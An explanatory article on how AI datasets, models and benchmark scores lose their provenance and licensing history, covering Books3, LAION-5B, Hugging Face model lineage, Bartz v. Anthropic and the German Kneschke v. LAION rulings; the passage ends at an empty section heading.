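# Provenance Laundering in AI Supply Chains: How Data, Models and Test Scores Lose Their History, and How Users Could Check It

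## What data, models and test scores carry from one hand to the next

Provenance laundering occurs when an artifact's history is lost or replaced as it passes through an intermediary whose standing makes that history look settled. In AI, the artifact is a dataset, a trained model or a test result. Its provenance is where it actually came from and what people did to it. The intermediary can be any party between the original source and the final user, such as a university that publishes a dataset, a nonprofit that cleans one, a website that hosts a model, or a programmer who retrains a model and posts the result under a new name. "Laundering" here describes the effect and does not imply that anyone intended it.

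AI developers usually build on existing work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how the 1.86 million models then listed on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, descend from one another. GitHub, a code-hosting site, holds many of the applications that use these models.

A dataset is a collection of text, images or other records used to train a model. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so copying the weights copies the model. A test score is a single number that summarizes a model's performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. None of these contains a readable record of its own history. The sentences in a dataset don't show who owns them, and a file of several billion weights looks much the same whatever went into it. The history is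 recorded separately, in a label, a paper or a web page, and is easily separated from the data, model or score it describes.

### What falls away at each hop

Much training data begins with scraping, the automated copying of web pages or files in bulk. Scrapers collect the text and images but usually not the owners' terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. It circulated under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse a work, although the books' rights holders had not given permission. Models trained on the books, among them Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, were then released under their own terms, so their users saw neither the MIT label nor any sign that the rights were missing.

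When researchers release a collection, it gains a paper, a citation and often an institution's name, but no rights that the collectors never had. A license on the collection covers what the collectors own, and the photographs or posts inside may belong to thousands of other people. Some well-known collections, such as the standard image training set ImageNet-1K, have no declared license. Yet Jewitt and colleagues point to a Facebook image model that was trained on ImageNet-1K and carries the permissive Apache-2.0 label.

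Training breaks the link further because a model's weights do not list its training data, so users depend on what the builder chooses to declare. Jewitt and colleagues found that 7.1% of Hugging Face models name their training datasets in the site's metadata. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators look up the details of the most downloaded models, and found that models with disclosed and available training data drew 39% of downloads in 2025, down from 79.3% in 2022. The two studies' figures are compatible if builders document popular models better than obscure ones and often do so outside the metadata field.

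Many new models are modified versions of old ones. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a base model that someone else has trained and continues training it on new data. Developers also quantize models (store the weights at lower precision so that the models run on smaller machines), attach adapters (small sets of extra weights), and merge models by combining their weights, which gives the result more than one parent. A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its weights descend. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot of Hugging Face, one IBM base model had 146 derivatives in a family tree five generations deep. Across the site, they found that licenses tend to become looser or more open from one generation to the next, sometimes departing from the parent's terms. Model cards, the pages on which developers document their models, also get shorter with each generation. The trees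 include only the links that developers declared, so a fine-tuned model whose developer never named the parent does not appear as a descendant.

A re-upload, or mirror, can leave a model's weights unchanged but list them under a different name. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of groups that convert other people's models into more convenient formats. Three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. These conversions are useful because many people could not run the originals, but they also mean that many users first encounter a model under a name other than its maker's.

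Distillation leaves less evidence of a model's origins. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and no weights need to pass between them. Unless the developer records the teacher's identity, later users have little evidence of which model it was. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B has several such steps in its history. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives its documented parent as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distilling its own R1 model into weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. Neither Chinese company appears in the NVIDIA model's name, but NVIDIA did disclose the parent, so a user can trace the chain by reading the documentation.

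The last step is integration, when a programmer builds a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues cite ai-gradio, a GitHub project that integrates a model from the company Upstage. The model's license forbids commercial use, but ai-gradio declares no license, so a business that uses it gets no warning of the restriction.

Test scores lose the record of how the test was run. In 2023, people reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to a model and grades its answers. To interpret a score, a reader also needs to know who ran the test, what settings they used, and whether they ran the model on their own machine or through a company's servers. Most published scores lack some of this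 information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of the results it examined.

### Why a name stands in for a check

Recovering a lost history takes hours of reading across several sites, and sometimes the information does not exist. Relying on a respected name is quicker and often sensible, since a university has a reputation to protect and a large platform has rules. But the name is evidence of less than people assume. A university's name is decent evidence that competent people assembled a dataset, but much weaker evidence that the people whose work is in it agreed to its inclusion. Hugging Face displays the license that the uploader selected. A reader can tell from a well-known benchmark's name roughly which questions the model was given, but not how the tester asked them.

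Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in GitHub applications. To verify a base model, 60% of the publishers and 40% of the users rely on platform metadata such as tags and model cards. Academic papers come next (56% and 34.7%), then the organization's reputation (48% and 24.2%). Fewer inspect the model directly (24% and 14.7%). Publishers write their own tags and cards, so the most common way to verify a model is to read its publisher's own account on a site that people trust. Fewer than a third of either group trace a model's lineage past its immediate parent.

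The survey also gives some evidence that prestige does not drive these choices. Only 9.8% of publishers and 12.5% of users rated a known organization as critical when selecting a model, far fewer than rated model size or documentation as critical. Both findings can be true, because a developer may pick a model for its size and then treat a familiar publisher as reason enough not to look further. About 6% of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

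All of this can happen without bad faith. Nearly two thirds of the publishers said that time pressure often or always keeps them from documenting a model fully, while about one in eight said the same of competitive concerns. These are self-reports, and a publisher hiding a source would have little reason to admit it. Still, the innocent explanation fits much of what people see on these sites. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that application developers may not realize that a model's terms apply to the software they build around it, or may assume that their own license overrides those terms.

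### What the licenses require

A license is a permission with conditions. The licenses people attach to AI artifacts come from software, publishing and, more recently, AI companies and research groups.

| Class | Examples | What it means for the next user |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Anyone may use, change and sell the work, usually on condition that they keep the copyright notice and license text. |
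| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code under the same license. |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Anyone may adapt the work but must distribute modified versions on the same terms. |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Anyone may use and adapt the work for purposes other than commercial ones. |
| AI-specific use restrictions | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Users may run and adapt the model but must avoid listed uses, which can include surveillance or medical decisions. |
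| None declared | An empty field, "unknown" | The owner normally keeps all rights. |

The share-alike and non-commercial conditions follow the definitions of Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the "CC" licenses. A user who wants to do more than either condition allows can still ask the owner for permission.

A missing license, as in the last row, does not mean an absence of restrictions, though many people read it that way. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and a license is how the owner permits others to use it. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* states that without a license, "no one may reproduce, distribute, or create derivative works". A platform's terms of service may still let other members view and copy a public project within the site, and copyright law permits some uses without the owner's consent. An entry of "other" is ambiguous, because it may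 stand for real terms that fit none of the menu's options.

License laundering means removing or replacing license terms as an artifact moves downstream. Jewitt and colleagues distinguish two forms. In "unknown laundering", an artifact with no declared license, such as ImageNet-1K, feeds into one with a definite license label. In "category laundering", one class of license replaces another, as when a builder uses a share-alike dataset in a model and releases the model under a permissive license.

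### An example: all-MiniLM-L6-v2

Both forms occur in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that much search software uses. It turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that a program can find texts with similar meanings by comparing lists. Jewitt and colleagues, who traced 232,270 chains from dataset to application, counted 1,656 GitHub applications that integrate it. The model carries the Apache-2.0 label, and a programmer who sees the label will probably conclude that the model is free to reuse. Its builders declare 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms that the Apache label does not pass on. The label may turn out to be harmless, because it is legally disputed whether a set of weights counts as a modified version of the text it was trained on, but a programmer cannot learn of that dispute from the label.

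The 21 datasets tagged on the repository page for sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* are also an incomplete list. The longer model card, which the user sox90 re-uploaded under the same title, has a table of about 1.17 billion training pairs. Of these, 726 million, or 62%, come from Reddit comments posted between 2015 and 2018, but Reddit is not among the tags. The 62% is a share of the available pool, not of the pairs used in training. The builders sampled each source with its own weight, and the batch size and number of steps on the card imply that the model was trained on about 102 million pairs, under a tenth of the total. Nobody concealed the Reddit data, which is listed first in the table, but a program that audits licenses by reading tags would miss this source, the largest in the pool.

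The builders fine-tuned an existing model, nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, during a community event that Hugging Face organized with help from Google engineers. Here too, the card refers readers to another page, the base model's own card, for how that model was pretrained.

The user priyaganesh2050 offers an unmodified copy of the weights in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (mirror)*. Its card credits the original authors, keeps the Apache-2.0 label and links to the original page for the canonical version, but omits the training data entirely. The sox90 copy keeps the data table but has no notice that it is a copy, so the original builders' sentence "We developed this model" now appears under another user's name.

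### Six kinds of supply-chain information

A user who asks where a model comes from may therefore want any of several answers. Chang and colleagues, who work at the networking company Cisco and the model-analysis company VAIL, proposed six categories in August 2026:

1. Organizational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributes the model.
2. Model-weight provenance: the chain of base models, fine-tunes, merges, formal distillation and other operations that produced the weights.
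3. Data provenance: the sources of the training and evaluation data, and what people did to them.
4. Model-mediated training influence: other models that generated synthetic data, labels, critiques or reward signals for the training.
5. Operational control: who hosts the system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it.
6. Behavioral characteristics: similarities that an observer can measure, which may be evidence of a shared origin without proving one.

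A publisher's name provides part of the information in the first category and none in the others. The categories can also vary independently. For example, a company that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines may have a foreign developer in the first category and full control in the fifth. The line between the second and fourth categories is partly a convention. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as ancestry, but not training on another model's synthetic data alone, although both can pass a teacher model's tendencies to a student. The scheme covers only models, so test conditions need a separate record.

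People who accept all of these facts still disagree about whether the loss of history is a wrong and what a downstream user should rely on. Critics say that universities and nonprofits collect data that companies could not safely take for themselves, and that the companies then profit from it. Defenders see ordinary open research that needs better labels. As for what users should rely on, some people favor written records, such as a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the datasets and base models in a system). Others want attestations, which are signed statements by a named party or device that something is true of an artifact. A third group would test the model for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern in its weights or answers that tends to survive modification and so indicates its lineage. Some also doubt that ancestry matters much if a user can test how the model behaves.

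## The charge that research groups shield the companies that profit

In September 2022 Andy Baio, an American programmer and writer, published the essay *AI Data Laundering* on his website, Waxy. In the subtitle he accused academic and nonprofit researchers of shielding technology companies from accountability. Meta had just announced Make-A-Video, a model that generates videos from text, and Baio had been looking into where the training footage came from.

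Earlier that year, in a Waxy post about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, he had worried about "the ethics of laundering human creativity" by training a model on a huge body of copyrighted work. In the September essay he turned to the organizations that gather such work. His charge is partly that the data's history gets lost, but mainly that the arrangement lets companies avoid responsibility. Even when a dataset's history is public, a company that profits from it can say that someone else did the collecting.

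### From research project to product

Baio's argument describes a route with four steps:

1. A company supports a university group or a nonprofit, usually with money or computing power.
2. The group copies material from the web in bulk, following research norms under which people rarely ask each owner for permission.
3. The group publishes the dataset, or a model trained on it, and lets anyone use it, companies included.
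4. The company builds a product on what the group published.

The company gets roughly what it would have had by copying the material itself, but may be in a better legal position. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one factor judges consider is whether the use is commercial. In 2022 it was unclear whether training a model on copyrighted work was infringement. Baio thought copyright owners would have a harder case if a noncommercial group had collected the data and trained the model. In a passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* highlighted, he wrote that outsourcing this work to such groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability".

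An owner who objects also has a practical problem, because the nonprofit that copied the work probably has little money and no product to withdraw, and the company can say it used a public resource like everyone else.

One of Baio's main examples was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that came out in August 2022 and made the startup Stability AI famous. Stability got the images through LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes lists of web links to captioned pictures, and the method from CompVis, a research group under Björn Ommer that had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich. The CompVis researchers already had a program called Latent Diffusion when they accepted Stability's offer of a supercomputer, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Baio reported that Stability also paid for computing at LAION.

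Each party can truthfully describe its own part as modest. LAION distributes links, so whoever trains a model has to download the pictures. The lab downloaded them for research. Stability supplied computers and promoted the resulting model. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* reports that Stability raised $101 million at a $1 billion valuation within months of the launch, although its finances later deteriorated.

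All of this was public. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, told Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, that Stability served as "a catalyst" and that Stable Diffusion built on the CompVis lab's work. The Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press* reproduces a post from November 2022 in which he credits the Munich group with the model. LMU's *Structures in the fog* makes the same claim. But a photographer whose pictures were in the training data couldn't tell from knowing who had made the model whom to hold responsible.

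Later events at LAION fit the critics' picture. The nonprofit withdrew LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, after Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported. The withdrawal did not change the models that companies had already trained. A critic in Tech Policy Press saw the affair as evidence of continuing negligence in how the industry gets its data. Demand for such datasets has not fallen. CommonPool, a later dataset of the same kind, holds 12.8 billion image-text samples, and the audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) put its downloads at more than two million, including half a million in October 2024.

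### Video clips and faces

Meta built Make-A-Video using two datasets that other organizations had collected. Researchers at the University of Oxford had assembled the first, WebVid-10M. The programmer Simon Willison built a tool for browsing it and found that all 10.7 million clips came from Shutterstock, which sells stock footage. The clips still had Shutterstock's watermark, so anyone who watched a few would have known the source without reading any documentation.

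The second source was a Microsoft Research Asia dataset of 100 million clips, which Microsoft's researchers had cut from more than three million YouTube videos. Meta used 10 million of the clips. Baio noted that the researchers disclosed the YouTube source in their paper but not on the dataset's GitHub page. A developer who downloads data from a project page may never open the paper.

Neither dataset is sufficient evidence for the four-step route. Meta clearly trained on footage that academics had scraped when it used WebVid-10M, but using a dataset after its release is not evidence of having sponsored it. Microsoft Research Asia is a corporate laboratory, so the YouTube videos did not pass through a university or nonprofit before reaching a company. Meta also presented Make-A-Video as research, not as a product for sale.

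The face datasets are older, and people had more personal reasons to object to them. University of Washington researchers built MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition, from photos on the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Creative Commons Biometrics*, by Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher who tracks such collections, describes a *New York Times* investigation which found that commercial, defense and law enforcement projects had used family and wedding photos from MegaFace. Harvey also built a search engine that let Flickr users check whether these collections included their pictures. The filmmaker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon photos in MegaFace and in Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset. Harvey's earlier study, *Origins and Endpoints* (2021), concluded that both academic and commercial developers had used images of millions of people without their knowledge. Even where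 a photographer had chosen a Creative Commons license, it covered the copyright in the picture and did not give consent on behalf of the people in it.

IBM, by comparison, published Diversity in Faces under its own name. After NBC reported that the dataset contained the faces of more than a million people, IBM faced a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of many. This is what we would expect if Baio is right, since IBM had no intermediary to take the blame. But one lawsuit is weak evidence, and Microsoft also scraped millions of faces itself for a dataset called MS-Celeb-1M. If outsourcing protected companies so well, it is a little surprising that two of the largest didn't use it.

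### Books3 and The Pile

Books3, the pirated book collection with the MIT label, has a better-documented history than most datasets because parts of that history came out in court. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, put it online in 2020. Each file held the extracted text of a book, and the file name was the only description of the book.

Soon afterwards EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, made Books3 one of the 22 sources in The Pile, a large free collection of text for training language models. The Pile's other sources included Wikipedia and court opinions, so a developer who wanted a good general mixture also got the pirated books. Jewitt and colleagues found no declared license for The Pile, and traced it to 2,139 applications on GitHub. Meta's researchers disclosed that they had trained LLaMA on the Books3 portion, and Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on The Pile.

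In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, forced the withdrawal of Books3. Its stated aim, quoted by Jewitt and colleagues, was to keep AI from becoming "an opportunity to launder copyright infringement". By then companies had already trained several models on the books, and copies of withdrawn datasets often stay in circulation.

Anthropic obtained the books without needing The Pile. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3 directly in January or February 2021, knowing that it consisted of pirated copies. Judge William Alsup issued the order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had brought. Mann also downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen),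 another pirate library, in June 2021, and Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

Alsup ruled that training language models on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper was also fair use. Downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent "research library" was not, even if Anthropic later trained models on some of them. Anthropic's own side had said at the hearing that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take whatever textbook you want, and Alsup thought this was exactly right.

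The judge had trouble establishing which models were trained on which books. He found that Anthropic had used portions of all three pirate libraries to train various models, but the company resisted giving a full account. It handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data and then took it back, and the parties were still disputing the spreadsheet when he ruled. If a federal judge could not get a complete history of a model's training data, a programmer choosing a model has little hope of getting one without the developer's help.

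### What the settlement covers

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), it is the largest known US copyright settlement. Jewitt and colleagues present the settlement as the eventual cost of Books3, but the court papers do not support this.

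The authors' lawyers had proposed one class for owners of books in Books3 and another for owners of books in LibGen and PiLiMi. In the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup accepted only the second. Anthropic had downloaded catalogs for LibGen and PiLiMi that listed titles, authors and ISBNs, so files could be matched to copyright registrations. Books3 had only its file names. Some gave a title and author, but others were private shorthand, such as "math" for a book called *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*. Another 1,284 files were empty, and about 3,750 held only part of a book. Alsup concluded that the lawyers had not shown a workable way to identify the books in Books3, and that waiting for one would hurt the other owners.

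So the missing catalog information helped Anthropic, which had downloaded the books. This was accidental, since nobody suggested that Presser had named the files badly to obstruct lawyers. But it is a clear case of lost provenance making a claim harder to bring, and the MIT label played no part in the loss.

The settlement pays about $3,000, before costs and fees, for each of 482,460 works on a fixed list, according to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). All of them were in the LibGen or PiLiMi files that Anthropic downloaded, and many were also in Books3. Anthropic's expert checked 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each of the three libraries. The owner of a listed book that was also in Books3 can collect because of the LibGen or PiLiMi copy. The owner of a book that Anthropic took only from Books3 gets nothing from the settlement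 but keeps the right to sue. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, one of the plaintiffs' own books, seems to be in this position, since the parties' searches of the pirated files found it only in Books3.

It is also uncertain how much of the pirated material reached the public through Claude. AP (2026) described the settlement as payment for pirated books that Anthropic had used to train Claude, but in the settlement agreement Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's findings if the models trained on those books stayed inside the company. The statement does not mention Books3. Jewitt and colleagues list Claude among the models trained on Books3, but the court's orders establish only that Anthropic trained some models on parts of it, and they do not name those models.

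Owners who take part in the settlement give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They keep claims about what its models produce, or about its conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Some authors asked for more, including source attribution in the models' answers and the deletion of models. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the listed books, but it may keep its models.

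### Influence or only benefit

What critics need to prove depends on which version of the charge they make. Baio writes that outsourcing *allows* companies to avoid accountability. To support that, a critic has to show that a company gained from data a noncommercial group collected, and that the arrangement left the company less exposed than if it had collected the data itself. The critic doesn't have to show that anyone planned this. Many readers will take "laundering" to mean the stronger claim that companies use research groups *in order to* escape liability. That claim requires evidence that a company's support affected what the group collected or released, and that the company gave that support partly to avoid liability.

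There is plenty of evidence that companies benefit. Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on pirated books, which is unusually direct evidence of the value of such data. Evidence that companies influence the research is much scarcer, and the best of it concerns Stable Diffusion. Stability's supercomputer must have affected how large a model the Munich researchers could train. But they had developed their method before Stability offered it, and the research already had ties to industry, since Patrick Esser, one of the two lead authors Mostaque named, worked at Runway, another AI company. PetaPixel also reported complaints that Mostaque had claimed too much credit for the model, which would be odd behavior for a company hiding behind a laboratory.

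*Bartz v. Anthropic* has the opposite weakness, with good evidence of motive but no intermediary. The internal messages show that people knew the books were pirated and preferred downloading them to negotiating with publishers. But Anthropic went to the pirate libraries itself, without a university or nonprofit in between, and the permissive label on Books3 did not deceive the man who downloaded it. The case shows that a company was willing to take what it had not paid for. That makes the stronger charge more believable in general, but does not prove it against Stability or Meta.

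Alsup's ruling partly undercuts and partly supports the idea that an intermediary reduces a company's legal exposure. He held that a commercial company's training was fair use, so on his view Anthropic didn't need a noncommercial group to do the training for it. Baio had expected the noncommercial setting to matter to the fair use question for training. But Anthropic got into trouble for how it acquired the books, and a research group can take over that acquisition for a company.

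Having another group assemble the data does not always protect a company. Books3 was already a packaged dataset when Anthropic found it, and Alsup still treated those copies as pirated. He also distinguished the case from Google's book-scanning project with university libraries, because the libraries had lawful copies and they and Google took great care to secure the scans. By this reasoning, the outcome depends on whether the source copies were lawful and what the company did with them, and a university's involvement does not settle either point.

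The protection would be greatest for a company that never receives the data, such as one that builds on a finished model like Stable Diffusion and downloads only the weights. Alsup's case did not involve such a company, and because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. Copyright owners can still sue whoever collected the data. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Germany, but a Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024.

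## The defense of open research releases

Kneschke lost because European law lets research organizations copy protected works for computer analysis without asking the owners. Defenders of groups like LAION rely heavily on that permission. They argue that a nonprofit that copies for research and gives away the results is doing what legislators intended when they allowed such copying. Defenders also claim that open release lets outsiders inspect data that companies would otherwise hide, and they blame bad labels rather than openness when terms go missing downstream.

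### Two exceptions for data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Germany added both to its Copyright Act.

| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| German Copyright Act | Section 60d | Section 44b |
| Who may copy | Research organizations, such as universities and noncommercial institutes | Anyone, including companies |
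| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form |

Under either exception, the copier doesn't have to pay the owner but must have lawful access to the work. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for anyone copying from a pirate library.

German legislators also foresaw something close to Baio's laundering charge. A research organization loses the research exception if it works with a private company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

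### The photograph

LAION built LAION-5B in the second half of 2021. It started with the web addresses and captions of pictures, taken from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that archives web pages. LAION downloaded the pictures, used software to check whether each caption matched its picture, and discarded the poor matches. It then published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and captions, without the pictures.

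One of the pictures was a watermarked preview of a Kneschke photograph on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to download or scrape its content. Kneschke found "heaps" of his photos in a LAION dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links to image files", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). This was true of the finished dataset, but Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made while building it.

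In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court found that LAION had copied a protected photograph without permission, but held that the research exception covered the copy (LG Hamburg, 2024). Kneschke, the photographer, had argued that collecting data is not research. The court held that research includes preparatory work toward later findings, and that it was enough for LAION to offer the dataset free to people who study neural networks. It also held that giving the dataset away made LAION's purpose noncommercial, regardless of how LAION was funded or who later used the dataset.

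The judges doubted that LAION could also rely on the general exception, because the agency's terms looked like a valid opt-out. LAION had argued that a sentence in ordinary English is not machine-readable. The judges were inclined to disagree, partly because LAION's own software could already process captions well enough to compare them with pictures. They left the point open because the research exception was sufficient.

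The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), both exceptions applied. The court held that a photographer can rely on an opt-out that his agency posted, but that this one was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. In response to the point about captions, the court said that a program that can match a caption to a picture cannot necessarily make sense of long terms of use, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

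The date of the download decided whether the website's plain-language ban counted as machine-readable. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the court asked what technology was widely available in late 2021, and Kneschke's examples, such as ChatGPT, came later. He also argued that someone could easily have written a suitable program in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. Language models can now read a website's terms, so a plain-language ban may well count as machine-readable today, and LAION's win on this point would be much less useful to someone who scraped the same site in 2026.

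### Whether a company controlled LAION

Kneschke also argued that LAION was too close to industry to use the research exception. He alleged that one company, whose name the published judgment omits, had financed the dataset and had employees in important posts at LAION. He cited a September 2021 chat in which a LAION cofounder urged colleagues to hurry because an employee of an AI company had arranged $5,000 in funding. According to Kneschke, the cofounder wanted to give the funder the data even if the public release was not ready.

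LAION replied that the first company had supplied computing power in the founding phase, as another organization had, but had given no money and received no preferential access. LAION's members were volunteers, so they earned their living elsewhere.

Neither court found decisive influence. The regional court said that two members' jobs at a company did not prove that the company controlled LAION's research, and that Kneschke had not alleged that the company got the dataset early. On the $5,000, the court did not decide whether a promise of early access would count as preferential access, because nothing suggested that the funder controlled LAION. The appeal court agreed that computing power and a small payment did not amount to control. It regarded commercial use as a normal consequence of open release because open-source results are "available to everyone, including commercial providers",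 according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release.

This answers the claim that companies use research groups *in order to* escape liability better than it answers Baio's milder claim that the arrangement *allows* them to. It is incomplete even as an answer to the stronger claim, because Kneschke had the burden of proof, and his failure to prove control does not establish that nobody had influence. On the milder claim, the courts accepted that companies might benefit but held that this made no difference to LAION's rights.

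### The company's own copy

A lawful research copy does not make a later commercial copy lawful. A company that trains on LAION-5B downloads the pictures itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. It cannot rely on the research exception as LAION did, because that exception, as LG Hamburg noted, does not cover commercial research. The company would need the general exception, and by the appeal court's reasoning a judge would assess any opt-out as of the date of the company's own download. An opt-out that failed against LAION in 2021 could therefore succeed against a company today.

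The agency's ban was on a separate usage page, but LAION's list links directly to the image. A company that follows the link without checking the rest of the site will not see the ban, although it may be bound by it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the general exception covers training at all. The regional court distinguished three stages (building a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make new pictures) and ruled only on the first. How far the appeal court went is disputed. Bird & Bird says the ruling confirms that the exception extends to training generative AI. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), from another law firm, says that it covers only the creation of datasets. Grünecker's account fits the result better, since the appeal court considered it irrelevant whether the later training also qualified as mining. The judges' favorable remarks about training suggest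 how they might rule in another case, but the outcome of Kneschke's case did not depend on them.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled less favorably for developers in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a suit by a German music rights society over song lyrics. According to the headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the general exception covers copies that developers make while assembling training data but not the training itself. The court also treated lyrics that the model had memorized as copies inside the model, according to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*. If that view survives the pending appeal, a company that downloads only a finished model's weights might be copying protected works.

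In July 2026 the same court ordered another developer to stop copying songs to train a music generator without the rights society's consent (LG München I, 2026). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, seems to take a more permissive view. He thinks training remains mostly allowed, although a chatbot's answers can infringe press publishers' rights, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026). His opinion does not bind the court.

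Kneschke took his case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which held a hearing on September 3, 2026. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, describes the arguments. Kneschke's lawyer said that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining, because it produces new information about whether the picture and caption match. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said that only the creation of the dataset was at issue and that the court might have to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would delay the final answer, and even a complete win for LAION would leave the companies' position unsettled.

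American law has no equivalent of the two mining exceptions, but fair use leads to a similar distinction between research and commercial use. The US Supreme Court said in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A research purpose therefore helps the university that releases a dataset, but a company that uses the dataset has to defend its own purpose. The source of the material also matters. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not.

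So the defense has worked so far for LAION's own copying, but it does not clear the companies downstream. This also weakens the laundering charge, because a company that relies on the nonprofit's legal position may get less protection than critics fear. To test that, though, a copyright owner has to find out which companies used the work and sue them separately.

### What outsiders can inspect

LAION told the Hamburg court that it contributes to research simply by publishing how it builds its datasets, since others can retrace the steps and build on them. Its paper on the dataset had 1,403 citations by April 2024. Citations show use more than inspection, but people did inspect the data. Kneschke could find his photographs, and Stanford researchers could find suspected abuse images, because LAION had published the list. Openness tends to produce the clearest evidence against open datasets,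 so counting known scandals will make them look worse than closed ones. Anthropic's training data, by contrast, was still partly in dispute after a federal judge examined the matter.

Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, the group behind The Pile, made a related argument when the group released a new dataset in June 2025. She wrote that copyright lawsuits had made companies much less transparent without meaningfully changing where developers get their data. EleutherAI has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible, since publishing a list of sources helps potential plaintiffs identify claims. The decline in disclosed training data that Longpre and colleagues measured is at least consistent with it.

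But an open dataset does not show who used it. Kneschke said certain commercial image services had been trained on LAION's data, and LAION denied this for two of them. Both sides had access to the dataset, but it could not settle the dispute.

### Better labels and the Common Pile

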